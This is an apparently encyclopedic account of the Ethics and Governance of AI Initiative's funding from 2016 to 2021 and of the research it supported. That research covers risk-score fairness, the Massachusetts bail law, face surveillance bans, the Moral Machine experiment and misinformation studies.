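# The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab

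## How the fund was created and how it gave out money, 2016 to 2017

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative was a philanthropic fund and research programme on the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). Two university centres ran it jointly from 2017 to 2022: Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and the Media Lab, an interdisciplinary technology laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Initiative gave about $23 million to 39 grantees, including university departments, civil liberties groups, newsrooms and a few small software companies.

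Etulain, Barry and Horváth give a detailed account of the fund's money in their 2022 evaluation of the Initiative for the consultancy Caribou Digital. The Miami Foundation, which managed the fund's finances, commissioned the report and supplied more than 200 internal documents. The evaluators conducted 30 interviews, 25 with grantees and three with the two centres. The sums therefore come from the fund's own files, and most of the opinions come from people who had received its money.

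### Two centres and the events of 2016

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, co-founded the Berkman Klein Center, and Urs Gasser was its executive director. The centre had already incubated Creative Commons, the organisation behind a widely used set of free copyright licences, and the Digital Public Library of America. Joichi (Joi) Ito had directed the Media Lab since 2011. The lab's work ranged more widely, with 27 research groups and more than 470 projects, including a powered ankle prosthesis, according to Omidyar Network (2017), one of the fund's donors. The two centres, which the fund's founders called its "anchor institutions", advised the Initiative, did much of its research and received most of its money.

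Etulain and colleagues say the idea arose amid several events in 2016. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported racial bias in the software scores that American courts use to assess defendants. On 7 May a driver died in Williston, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot engaged, the first death of its kind. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later named a truck driver's failure to yield as part of the probable cause. Misinformation spread on social media around the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election. In September, Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to promote good practice in the field.

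The evaluators drew up that list themselves years later. The funders' memories were less specific. Martin Tisné of Luminate, which later replaced Omidyar Network as a donor, recalled "a very rapidly moving field that hadn't taken shape at all". The US government had also taken an interest in AI. In July 2016 the White House and New York University hosted AI Now, a symposium on the near-term social effects of AI, and in October the administration published a report on the technology's future. President Obama also discussed AI with Ito in an interview for *Wired*, according to a Berkman Klein Center reading list.

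### The donors and the $27 million

The donors announced the $27 million fund from Miami on 10 January 2017, under its first name, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn, and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation, best known for supporting journalism, committed $5 million. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and Jim Pallotta, the investor who founded the Raptor Group, promised $1 million each. Founders of internet companies therefore provided $20 million of the total. Microsoft, a founder of the Partnership on AI, had completed its $26 billion purchase of LinkedIn the month before, as GeekWire noted in its report on the fund.

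Etulain and colleagues count $26 million raised. They give the same sums for the other four donors but do not list Pallotta, whose $1 million equals the difference. The fund still named him as a donor in July 2017. By September 2018, in the rules for a competition called *AI and the News* (2018), the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative thanked only the other four. The pledge may not have been paid, or the Initiative may have dropped his name for some other reason; the lists alone don't show which. Pledges and payments were made at different times. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *The Miami Foundation* (2017), dates its award to 7 August 2017, about seven months after the announcement.

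### What the founders wanted

According to the Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, the money was meant for projects anywhere in the world that would advance "ethical AI in the public interest", especially through applied research and teaching. The founders wanted lawyers, social scientists, philosophers and faith leaders to help shape the technology alongside engineers.

Their announcement offered five questions as a starting point. How should experts explain such a complicated field to everyone else? How can designers build moral values into a system from the start? What controls would reduce AI's harms and increase its benefits? How can more of the people AI affects take part in building it and judging its effects? How can engineers and entrepreneurs keep their ability to "innovate, create and profit" while the public interest is still considered? The founders evidently did not see themselves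 as the industry's opponents, but they thought universities could do something companies could not. In its answers to the public, the Knight Foundation suggested that basing the work at two academic institutions would bring in voices that "industry-driven" efforts might miss.

Zittrain explained the aim in more philosophical terms, saying that the many uses of AI shared "a shift of reasoning and judgment away from people". Zittrain thought this shift could free people for other pursuits, but could also mean that no one understood big decisions or could answer for them.

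The fund's first three subjects were all near-term ones: media and information quality, criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. In February 2017 Gasser told The Harvard Crimson, for *Get Smart*, that the Berkman Klein Center was "less focused on the longer-term risks of 'Big AI'", meaning the human-like machines of science fiction. Gasser worried about systems already in use, and asked whether judges and banks relied on algorithms that treated minorities unfairly, and whether social media algorithms were promoting fake news. The fund was also open to people with longer-range concerns. MIT News, in *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics*, named the physicist Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as a prospective adviser.

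### The first round, July 2017

The fund's first grants totalled $7.6 million and went to nine organisations. The anchor institutions received $5.9 million, or 78%, as the MIT Media Lab announced in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. Inside Philanthropy wrote in *Don't let the robots rule* (2017) that the main grantees would surprise nobody.

Seven other organisations shared $1.7 million. Two were meant to extend the discussion beyond North America and Europe. Digital Asia Hub, a Hong Kong group that the Berkman Klein Center had incubated, planned workshops and case studies on how AI was developing in Asia. ITS Rio, a Brazilian institute, would study AI in Latin America and host a symposium on inclusion with the Berkman Klein Center. The symposium drew over 170 people from more than 40 countries.

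Two more grants concerned the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's new data protection law, which was due to take effect in 2018. Access Now, a digital rights group, would help regulators write practical guidelines and inform the public and private sectors about what rights people had to an explanation of automated decisions. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, England, would bring lawyers and engineers together to work on interpretability, the problem of working out why a system produced a given result.

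The rest of the money went to research communities in the United States and to an international conference. AI Now, by then a research group in New York, would examine bias and data collection as AI entered existing infrastructure, including healthcare. Data & Society, also in New York, proposed to study the people who work inside supposedly automatic systems and how their labour becomes invisible. FAT ML, a network of researchers studying fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, wanted to hold a conference on technical methods.

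John Bracken, a Knight Foundation vice-president, told TechCrunch that the funders had looked for projects that would build networks across fields and complement the anchor institutions' work. Each grant came with deliverables for the next twelve months, according to the article, which the MIT Media Lab reposted as *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT*.

### Who decided

The January plan was for the donors and the two anchor institutions to form a governing board and distribute the awards together. The Knight Foundation listed eight "principals". Three were donors or their representatives: Hoffman, Omidyar and the Knight Foundation's president, Alberto Ibargüen. Four came from the anchor institutions: Ito and Tenzin Priyadarshi of the Media Lab, and Zittrain and Gasser of the Berkman Klein Center. The eighth, the law professor Danielle Citron, then at the University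 of Maryland, came from neither group. The anchor institutions, which were the largest recipients, therefore helped to govern the fund from its first day. This was public and by design, since the donors had picked two centres they trusted and asked them to find others. Ito described the result as a "dynamic network" in place of a new institution.

The fund adopted a more formal structure in October 2017, when it set up a steering committee of 18 members, six with votes, to advise on procedures and the choice of grantees. By then it had committed the year's money. Etulain and colleagues count nine grants for 2017, matching the nine organisations in the July round. The fund made another 15 grants in 2018 and 14 in 2019. The Miami Foundation held the money and handled the administration, as it already did for other organisations, including the Knight Foundation.

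According to the evaluators, the steering committee hired Tim Hwang as director to oversee all grants and coordinate the selection of projects with the two anchors. Hwang had worked on AI in Google's public policy team from 2014 to 2016, helping the company form its positions on questions such as jobs and fairness and explaining the technology to regulators and civil society groups. In a late 2017 VentureBeat interview, *Tim Hwang: governments probably don't need a minister of AI*, Hwang said the fund should choose projects by asking what would still be "systematically underinvested in to public detriment" despite all the money going into AI. Hwang's examples were tools to audit the scores that courts use, and federated learning, a way of training a model that leaves most personal data on people's own devices.

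The process was deliberately informal. Etulain and colleagues describe a "Silicon Valley mindset" of making quick decisions as opportunities and problems came up. This had advantages for a small fund in a field that changed every few months, but it also meant that an organisation's chances of funding depended a good deal on whether Hwang or someone at Harvard or MIT already knew about it.

### Three kinds of award

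The Initiative gave out money in three ways over its life. The sums below are from Etulain and colleagues, and the shares and averages are calculated from them.

| Kind of award | Awards | Total | Share | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the anchor institutions | 5 | $14,482,436 | 62% | $2.9 million |
| Network grants | 29 | $8,093,448 | 35% | $279,000 |
| AI and the News open call | 7 | $750,000 | 3% | $107,000 |
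| All awards | 41 | $23,325,884 | 100% | $569,000 |

The evaluators also mention 42 projects, one more than the 41 awards here. The three sums add up exactly to the total the evaluators report, so the extra project is more likely due to a difference in counting than to a missing grant.

The Berkman Klein Center received $8,314,773 in three annual grants, for 2017 to 2019, and the Media Lab received $6,167,663 in two, for 2017 and 2018. Part of this money paid for Assembly, a programme that brought technologists, managers and academics together for a few months to work on a shared problem. Assembly began in 2017 with a pilot on digital security, which included a class that Zittrain and Ito taught together. The organisers changed the subject to AI for the second year and sought data scientists, app developers, product managers, designers and public relations experts (Berkman Klein Center, *Join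 Our 2018 AI Assembly Cohort!*, 2017).

The 2018 Assembly cohort of twenty-one people started on 22 January. They spent two weeks forming teams, took a course on the ethics of AI with Ito and Zittrain, and then had twelve weeks to build something. The Berkman Klein Center's *Announcing the 2018 Assembly Cohort* lists several Google employees, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, and people from UNICEF and the White House's digital service. One participant, Kasia Chmielinski, called the team-forming stage "controlled chaos" in a magazine profile that the MIT Media Lab reposted as *Inside the R&D of AI ethics*. The cohort's best-known project was probably the Data Nutrition Project, which designs a standard label for datasets, like the one on a food packet, so that developers can check the data before they train a model on it. It became a separate organisation and later won its own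 grant of $230,000. A third cohort, of seventeen, followed in 2019 and included staff from DeepMind and the Partnership on AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *What We Created During Assembly 2019* (2019).

Network grants went to organisations that Hwang and the anchor institutions already knew. The largest was $750,000 in seed money for The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, and the smallest was $20,000 for a conference called WeRobot. Five of the 29 network grants, worth about $1.3 million, went to other parts of Harvard. Including those grants, Harvard and MIT received roughly 68% of everything the Initiative awarded. The evaluators' list also includes one grant to the University of Texas at Austin and one to Hwang for COGSEC, a 2021 online event on investigating disinformation. It lists them at "$400,000 each", but that would put the network grants some $340,000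 over their stated total, so $400,000 may be the combined amount.

In January 2017 the founders said they had no plans for an open call, but they held one in the autumn of 2018. Anyone in the world with an early-stage idea about AI and the news could apply for a share of $750,000. More than 500 applications arrived, half of them from outside the United States. Sixty-six became finalists (Berkman Klein Center, *Meet the 66 finalists in the AI and the News Open Challenge*, 2018). Nearly fifty outside readers and partners' staff helped sort the entries, including journalists, academics and employees of Google, Microsoft and Apple, but the Initiative made the final choice.

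Seven applicants won, about one in seventy. *Announcing the Winners of the AI and the News Open Challenge* describes a mixture of reporting and software projects. The *Seattle Times* would spend a year covering automation and work, the Argentine fact-checkers Chequeado would investigate automated decisions in Latin America, and a journalism school in New York would train reporters from community media. MuckRock and Legal Robot were building tools to sort through government documents and contracts, and a team at the Rochester Institute of Technology was working on detecting fake video and audio. Tattle, which made software for Indian fact-checkers dealing with rumours on WhatsApp, received $100,000. Tarunima Prabhakar, one of the two people behind it, told the evaluators that with the grant they left their full-time jobs and turned an open-source project into an organisation.

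## Research on risk scores and the campaign against face surveillance, 2017 to 2021

Criminal justice was one of the fund's first three subjects. Researchers at the two anchor institutions worked mainly on risk assessments, the statistical scores that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. Other grantees went to court to challenge secret software or campaigned against government use of facial recognition.

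### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's 2016 investigation made COMPAS the best-known commercial risk assessment in the country. The reporters found that it tended to overrate the risk of Black defendants and underrate that of white defendants. Defenders of such tools answered that what mattered was calibration, meaning that people with the same score should be equally likely to be re-arrested whatever their race. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) describes how this exchange came to dominate the debate about fairness in the courts.

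Critics of the tool wanted equal error rates, meaning that it should wrongly flag the same share of the people who stay out of trouble in each group. Defenders wanted something close to equal precision, meaning that when the tool flags someone as high-risk, it should be right equally often in each group. These names are less ambiguous than "predictive parity", a term researchers have used for both ideas.

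An invented example shows why a tool can't usually provide both. Police re-arrest 50% of one group of 1,000 people and 20% of another group of the same size. In each group, the tool flags 70% of the people who are later re-arrested, and 60% of the people it flags are re-arrested.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People re-arrested | 500 | 200 |
| People not re-arrested | 500 | 800 |
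| Re-arrested people the tool flagged | 350 | 140 |
| All people the tool flagged | 583 | 233 |
| Harmless people the tool flagged | 233 | 93 |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 47% | 12% |

The tool is equally precise in both groups and equally good at catching people, yet a harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to get a high-risk label. The reason is arithmetical:

share of harmless people flagged = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × share caught

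Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that police re-arrest. Precision and the share caught are the same for both groups, so only the term containing p differs. That term is 1 when the base rate is 50% and 0.25 when it is 20%, which produces the fourfold gap.

Designers can shift this inequality from one measure to another, but they can't eliminate it. If they flag only 12% of harmless people in both groups and keep precision at 60%, they catch just 17.5% of re-arrested people in the first group, against 70% in the second. If they instead catch 70% of re-arrested people and wrongly flag 20% of harmless people in both groups, a flag is right 78% of the time in the first group and 47% in the second. Barabas and colleagues cite a general result by Jon Kleinberg and others that the conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly.

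The base rates in the example also count arrests rather than crimes. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, they will re-arrest more of its residents for the same conduct, and neither kind of equality corrects for that.

### The argument against prediction

Chelsea Barabas and colleagues thought the fairness debate had stalled because both sides assumed that scores were for predicting. They argued that courts should instead use data to find out what lowers a person's risk. Barabas, Karthik Dinakar and Madars Virza worked at the Media Lab, and their co-authors, Ito and Zittrain, helped to govern the fund.

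They begin by dividing the history of risk assessment into four generations of tools. From the 1920s, trained professionals assessed offenders against a standard list of clinical questions and recommended rehabilitation, with no statistical check on their judgements. Critics in the 1970s considered this subjective and inaccurate, and many officials had also stopped believing in rehabilitation. The second generation of tools therefore used regression, a statistical method that finds the weights which best predict an outcome. The predictions were based on fixed facts such as age and criminal record, so officials could use them when deciding whom to keep locked up but learned little about how to help anyone.

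From the 1980s, a third generation added circumstances that can change, such as employment and drug use, although many of these predicted less well. By the 1990s, designers were also including intelligence, self-esteem and psychological disorders in a fourth generation meant to match offenders with suitable treatment.

The paper argues that the goals of risk assessment changed while the statistics stayed the same. Regression keeps a variable if it helps to predict re-arrest, whether or not it causes crime. In an example borrowed from two other researchers, Prins and Reich, intensive policing leads to more re-arrests and also makes people resent the police. Resentment will then predict re-arrest, and a court might send people to therapy for it, but the arrests will continue as long as the patrols do.

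Regression can also miss real causes. If nearly everyone who enters the criminal justice system is poor, poverty won't help distinguish those who return from those who don't, and it may drop out of the model even if it causes much of the crime. Tools developed mostly with data on white men may overlook common routes into crime among women, such as childhood sexual abuse. The authors think machine learning doesn't solve any of these problems, because it looks for the same kind of correlation among more variables.

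They propose causal inference instead. Researchers would assign people at random to a treatment or a comparison group and see whether the outcomes differed. Where they couldn't do that, they would compare similar people who happened to receive different treatments. Machine learning would still be useful for suggesting what to test. The authors cite a randomised trial in Philadelphia in which, by their account, light supervision of low-risk offenders reduced new crime more than intensive supervision did. They also cite a Florida study that matched similar defendants and found that electronic monitoring reduced new crime, though the reduction was smallest among violent offenders.

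Such evidence was scarce. A survey cited in the paper found that only 16% of evaluations in American criminal justice used randomised experiments. Some people object to placing prisoners or defendants in a comparison group that receives no help. The paper responds that medicine faced the same problem and developed rules for ethical trials, and that nobody would now accept a new drug without such trials.

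They presented the paper in New York in February 2018, at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. The Initiative had also helped to pay for the conference. Etulain and colleagues report that a $166,714 grant to Cornell University allowed the organisers of FAT ML, until then a small annual workshop attached to larger machine learning conferences, to start an independent conference. It later joined the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, and became known as FAccT. Solon Barocas, one of its organisers, told the evaluators of "countless stories" of people from different disciplines who met there and wrote a paper together for the following year's conference.

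### How well the argument stands up

Supporters of risk assessments argue mainly that the scores predict better than judges do and can replace cash bail, which keeps people who can't pay in jail before trial.

Barabas and colleagues don't really dispute the first claim. They say accuracy is the wrong question, and that judges and officials often misread or misuse scores. Some judges, for example, have cited a score during sentencing that was meant only for planning probation. A more accurate score may therefore not lead to better decisions. The Initiative gave Harvard's engineering school $135,000 to study how judges' decisions changed when they saw the main factors behind a pretrial score, but the researchers had published no results by the time of the 2022 evaluation.

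The claim about bail is harder for the authors to answer because they agree that cash bail does harm, and they cite research showing that high bail amounts increase reoffending in the long run. If a court can release more people by using a score, introducing it may be a useful intervention, even if it doesn't help explain the causes of crime. The paper doesn't compare outcomes for defendants under cash bail and under risk scores.

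A trial can show that supervision helps defendants on average, but a court with limited staff still needs some estimate of risk to decide whom to supervise. Prediction and causal inference therefore seem more complementary than opposed here. The argument for causal inference is most convincing for sentencing, probation and parole, where officials choose treatments and have time to see whether they work.

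Their historical argument confuses correlation with cause, a mistake they warn against. They say predictive tools fuel the rise in American incarceration, which occurred during the same decades that statistical scores spread. But legislators were also introducing sentencing guidelines and other harsh policies, and the paper doesn't separate the effects of those policies from the effects of the scores.

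### The letters to the Massachusetts legislature

While writing the paper, the researchers were also involved in a dispute over a criminal justice bill, which the Massachusetts Senate passed on 27 October 2017. The bill would require the state's pretrial services to "create or choose a risk assessment tool" to help judges decide whom to release. The tool would have to be tested in the state for economic, racial and gender bias.

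Eleven Harvard and MIT researchers replied on 9 November with *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* (Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues, 2017). They accepted that scores "may have a place" in the courts and might sometimes improve on existing practice. They asked legislators to study the matter, ideally before requiring any tool and at least before buying or building one. Deciding what counts as "high risk", they wrote, is a matter of policy, not mathematics. They wanted separate scores for separate dangers, because a defendant who may miss court through mental illness poses a different problem from one who may commit a violent crime. They also compared buying risk assessments to buying electronic voting machines after the disputed 2000 election, when many local governments became tied to unreliable products whose code they couldn't properly inspect.

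A second letter went out while a committee was reconciling the House and Senate bills, both of which had provisions on risk assessments, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Staffers Join Letter to MA Legislators* (2018). The clinic is a legal practice for Harvard students based at the Berkman Klein Center. In this firmer letter, *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues said the right approach was "not a mandate in favor of adoption" and warned that courts might find it hard to give up a tool once they started using it.

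Etulain and colleagues write that the legislation "was modified in line with their recommendations". The text of the law supports this, as the Massachusetts Legislature passed it in April 2018 without the Senate's requirement. One section sets up a pretrial services office to reduce unnecessary detention and remind defendants of their court dates, which is closer to the help that Barabas and colleagues favoured than to a score. Another creates a commission on bail, with instructions to evaluate "the potential to use risk assessment factors" in bail decisions.

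It is less clear whether the letters caused the change. The evaluators' evidence is the two centres' own reports to the fund and an interview with Ito. Other groups also opposed the scores. The Massachusetts Bail Fund, a charity that pays bail for people who can't afford it, had joined 21 other groups in asking the House to leave bail law alone. It objected that scores judge people by the groups they belong to and that factors such as money and length of residence stand in for race and class. By the Bail Fund's account, the House leadership's draft made no substantial changes to bail. The Massachusetts Legislature's *House No. 4011* (2017) dates that draft to 6 November, three days before the first letter. Supporters of scores then proposed an amendment to require them, and the Bail Fund cited the researchers' letter in its campaign against it. The letters probably helped, but they added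 expert support to a position that House leaders and local campaigners had already taken.

The researchers' views hardened over time. In July 2019 Zittrain and 26 other academics signed a statement that pretrial scores suffer from "serious technical flaws". According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Technical flaws pretrial risk assessments raise grave concerns* (2019), the signatories thought no existing tool could adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's.

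The bail commission's report that December, *Final Report of the Special Commission to Evaluate Policies and Procedures* (2019), did not recommend risk assessments "at this time". Commission members worried that arrest data would carry bias into the scores, and that companies kept their methods secret. They also thought Massachusetts had little to gain, because judges there were detaining about 9% of defendants before trial, and 86% of those released came to all their court dates. Massachusetts judges may not set bail based on how dangerous a defendant seems, so only a score for missing court would have been useful.

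Nobody can observe whether the detained 9% would have come to court, so the figures can't show whether judges were choosing well, and some of those people may have been jailed needlessly. But the figures do show why the argument for scores was weaker in Massachusetts than in states that jailed many more people before trial. New Jersey had adopted a score when it ended cash bail for some crimes. California had passed a similar law, which was on hold pending a referendum and had also caused a quarrel with the Partnership on AI.

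The commission also decided to keep cash bail. Atara Rich-Shea, who ran the Massachusetts Bail Fund and sat on the commission, welcomed its decision on risk scores. But Rich-Shea told reporters that the hoped-for "culture shift" had not happened in the courts, according to WGBH's *State commission recommends keeping cash bail in Massachusetts at least for now* (2020).

Its recommendation covered only bail and was not a ban. At a hearing described by the Cyberlaw Clinic (2019), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts told legislators that public bodies in the state were already using risk assessments outside bail, including in juvenile probation. The hearing concerned Representative Sean Garballey's bill to create a commission on automated decisions by government. Garballey was sponsoring another such bill in July 2023. In its *Testimony in Support of H.64 and S.33* (2023),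 the ACLU of Massachusetts said that these systems were widely used "with No Regulation or Oversight".

### Secret software and a test for discrimination

Defendants usually see their score but not the calculation behind it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used a $235,000 grant to challenge such secrecy in other criminal cases. In *New Jersey v. Pickett*, a state court cited the group's work in ruling for a defendant. A federal court in Pennsylvania then followed that decision in *US v. Ellis* and agreed with arguments the EFF had submitted. The EFF also worked with the ACLU of Pennsylvania on a brief defending people's right to challenge DNA analysis software that linked them to a crime. The court held that the software company's interest in secrecy could not outweigh the defendant's rights, and ordered the company to show the defence its code.

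Etulain and colleagues overstate the EFF's victories when they describe them as reversing "the use of AI to implicate or imprison". Access to the code lets a defence expert look for mistakes, but prosecutors can still use the software's results if the code withstands that scrutiny.

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, which received $365,000, studied how to measure discrimination. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued that a program can't decide what is fair under European law because too much depends on a judge's assessment of the circumstances. They proposed a measure called conditional demographic disparity (CDD) to give judges consistent evidence. Suppose women are 60% of the applicants a university rejects and 45% of those it accepts. The demographic disparity (DD) is the difference, 0.15. An analyst then repeats the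 calculation within each department and averages the results, weighted by the number of applicants: CDD = (1/n) × Σ nᵢDDᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of applicants to department i and n is the total. If the result is zero, the overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that reject most people. A judge would still have to decide whether that explanation is acceptable. Amazon added the measure to SageMaker Clarify, a tool its cloud customers can use to check their AI systems for bias, and publicly credited the Oxford research. This is one of the Initiative's best-documented effects on a company, though Amazon's customers don't have to run the test or act on what they find.

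### The campaign against face surveillance

The Initiative gave the ACLU of Massachusetts $500,000, one of the larger network grants. The ACLU asked cities and towns in the state to ban face surveillance, the government use of facial recognition to identify or track people. It used part of the grant to hire a policy lawyer, Emiliano Falcon-Morano, and told the evaluators that the hire had allowed it to run a statewide education campaign and win local bans.

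The campaign, Press Pause on Face Surveillance, began in June 2019, according to a timeline by the ACLU of Massachusetts (2023). That same month, Somerville became the first East Coast city to ban government use of the technology (national ACLU, *Somerville Becomes First East Coast City to Ban Government Use*). Brookline and Northampton followed late in the year. Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, passed its ban in January 2020, and Springfield acted a month later.

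On 24 June 2020, Boston's city council voted unanimously to ban the use of face surveillance. According to the ACLU's *Boston Bans Face Recognition Surveillance* (2020), the organization had just revealed that police in Michigan had wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and daughters because of a false facial recognition match. The city said in its notice, *City Council votes to ban the use of face surveillance*, that the technology was less accurate for African American and Asian American faces, and also mentioned the new surveillance tools that governments were adopting during the COVID-19 pandemic.

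Easthampton's ban was the seventh in the state. Worcester's was the eighth, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Worcester passes municipal ban face surveillance technology*. Etulain and colleagues give the total as eight, but also quote the ACLU as saying seven. The ACLU answered their survey on 1 November 2021, probably before Worcester voted, which would explain the difference.

The grant gave the ACLU more staff for this work, but it doesn't account for every vote. San Francisco had already passed a ban, and Somerville's came just as the Massachusetts campaign was starting. Both cities' measures were part of a wider ACLU effort to give local communities control over police surveillance. The bans also applied only to municipal government. State agencies could still use the technology, so the ACLU wanted a statewide moratorium until legislators had agreed on safeguards. More than 50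 organisations supported the moratorium, as did nearly eight in ten Massachusetts voters in a poll cited in the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Brookline bans municipal use face surveillance*.

Other cities' rules relied on disclosure. The EFF belonged to a coalition that persuaded New York's council to pass the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act in 2020, which requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance tool they use and take public comments. Boston added similar rules in October 2021, when its council voted unanimously to put surveillance technology under its oversight.

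The state legislature responded with another commission to study whether Massachusetts should tighten its rules on government use of facial recognition. In March 2022 the commission recommended tighter rules.

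## Research on autonomous machines, online misinformation and rules for AI, 2017 to 2021

The fund's other two starting subjects were self-driving cars and the quality of online information, and researchers ran very large experiments on both. Other grantees worked on general rules for AI. The influence of that work is harder to trace because many organisations were advising the same governments.

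### The Moral Machine

The Media Lab's most widely reported project was the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill. Iyad Rahwan's research group put it online in June 2016, seven months before the donors announced the fund, so the Initiative was supporting an existing experiment. Visitors saw two versions of an accident in which the car's brakes had failed. One group of characters would die if the car stayed on course, and another would die if it swerved. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred.

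Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, explain how the software built these dilemmas. Each group had one to five characters from a cast of 20. A session had 13 dilemmas, one entirely random and two for each of six contrasts: men and women, young and old, fit and unfit, high and low status, humans and pets, and more and fewer lives. In every dilemma, the software randomly chose which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas. More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

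The researchers used conjoint analysis, a method for working out how much each feature of a complicated choice matters. They calculated an "average marginal component effect" for each one. For age, this is:

effect of age = probability of sparing young characters − probability of sparing elderly characters

Both probabilities are averages over all the other features. The software varied those features at random, so they couldn't explain the difference. The effect of age was 0.49. One group always survives, so visitors choosing between young and old saved the young about three times in four.

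Only the preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer were about as strong. Visitors also favoured people crossing legally and, less strongly, women, fit people and those of high status. They cared little whether the car swerved or whether the victims were passengers. About 493,000 visitors answered questions about their own age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these factors changed the preferences much or reversed any of them.

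Differences between countries were larger. The team calculated all nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then used an algorithm to group countries with similar results. A Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. An Eastern cluster included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern cluster included Latin America, France and some territories France had once ruled. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where people also had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

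Some of these differences correlated with national conditions. Respondents in countries with greater income inequality favoured high-status characters more, and those in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. The paper suggests explanations but doesn't claim to have established the causes.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had issued its rules in 2017, the year before the paper appeared. One rule puts human life above animal life, as the Moral Machine's visitors did. Another leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but prohibits any distinction by age or other personal features. According to Etulain and colleagues, the Media Lab, a grantee, told the fund that one member of the commission had called the research important to the drafting. The ban on distinguishing by age went against one of the public's strongest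 preferences, so the project may have influenced which questions the commission discussed, but probably not its answer on age.

### Should cars follow the public's preferences?

The main objection is that a popular preference is not a moral justification. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that preferences are facts about people, and that adding them up can't establish what is right. Visitors may have been expressing prejudices rather than views about justice.

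Awad had called the project purely descriptive, according to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), but researchers soon proposed using the data to automate decisions. Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, including several of the Moral Machine's creators, designed a system that estimates how much weight each person gives each feature, averages the weights, and picks the highest-scoring outcome. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) shows mathematically that under such averaging a minority can win less than its proportional share of disputed cases, even if everyone answers honestly. Researchers have also begun comparing language models' answers with people's on the same nine contrasts, as in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025).

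The visitors were not a representative sample of the public either. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this, and say recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been nearly impossible. They are somewhat reassured that the clusters resemble known cultural groupings. But a plausible pattern across countries doesn't show that the visitors from any one country thought like other people there.

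"The Moral Machine Experiment" accepts that the public need not have the final say on the ethics of driverless cars, but it predicts that people will refuse to buy or tolerate cars whose rules they find unacceptable. It says a government that gives children no special priority should therefore be ready to explain itself when a car kills one. This is a good reason to find out what people think, but it doesn't justify programming their average preferences into cars.

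The website also may not have measured what people want. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, pointed out that visitors couldn't ask for equal treatment. Their main study included 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to choose which group a car should save, while others could also say that it should treat both equally. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. In another study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that ignored age, gender and status to one that considered them. Bigman and Gray asked readers to imagine the same website forcing people to choose between Black and white victims. The results might reveal racial bias, but few people would conclude from them that the public wanted racist cars.

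In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's paper, Awad's team objected to the wording, because the first two options mentioned killing while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. When Bigman and Gray changed the third option in a follow-up study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad's team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to state their preferences directly and could leave any slider in the middle. Most still favoured the young but wanted rich and poor treated equally, even though their earlier choices had favoured people of high status.

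The sliders started at positions estimated from each visitor's previous answers, which may have influenced where people left them. Both teams' evidence now suggests that people favour equal treatment regardless of status. The teams still disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment regardless of age, so the Moral Machine's figure of 0.49 is not a reliable estimate of what people would want from a real car.

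### Accuracy prompts and posted rules

The Initiative gave the University of Regina in Canada $275,000 for misinformation research led by the psychologist Gordon Pennycook. The best-known result is *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, which Pennycook, Ziv Epstein and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021. They studied whether people share false news because they believe it or because they aren't thinking about whether it is true.

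They first showed 1,015 Americans a set of true and false political headlines. Participants asked to judge accuracy rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones. Those asked what they would share chose true headlines only 6 points more often. Most participants also said it was important to share only accurate news. The researchers concluded that many people could recognise false stories but were paying attention to something else, such as whether a story suited their politics.

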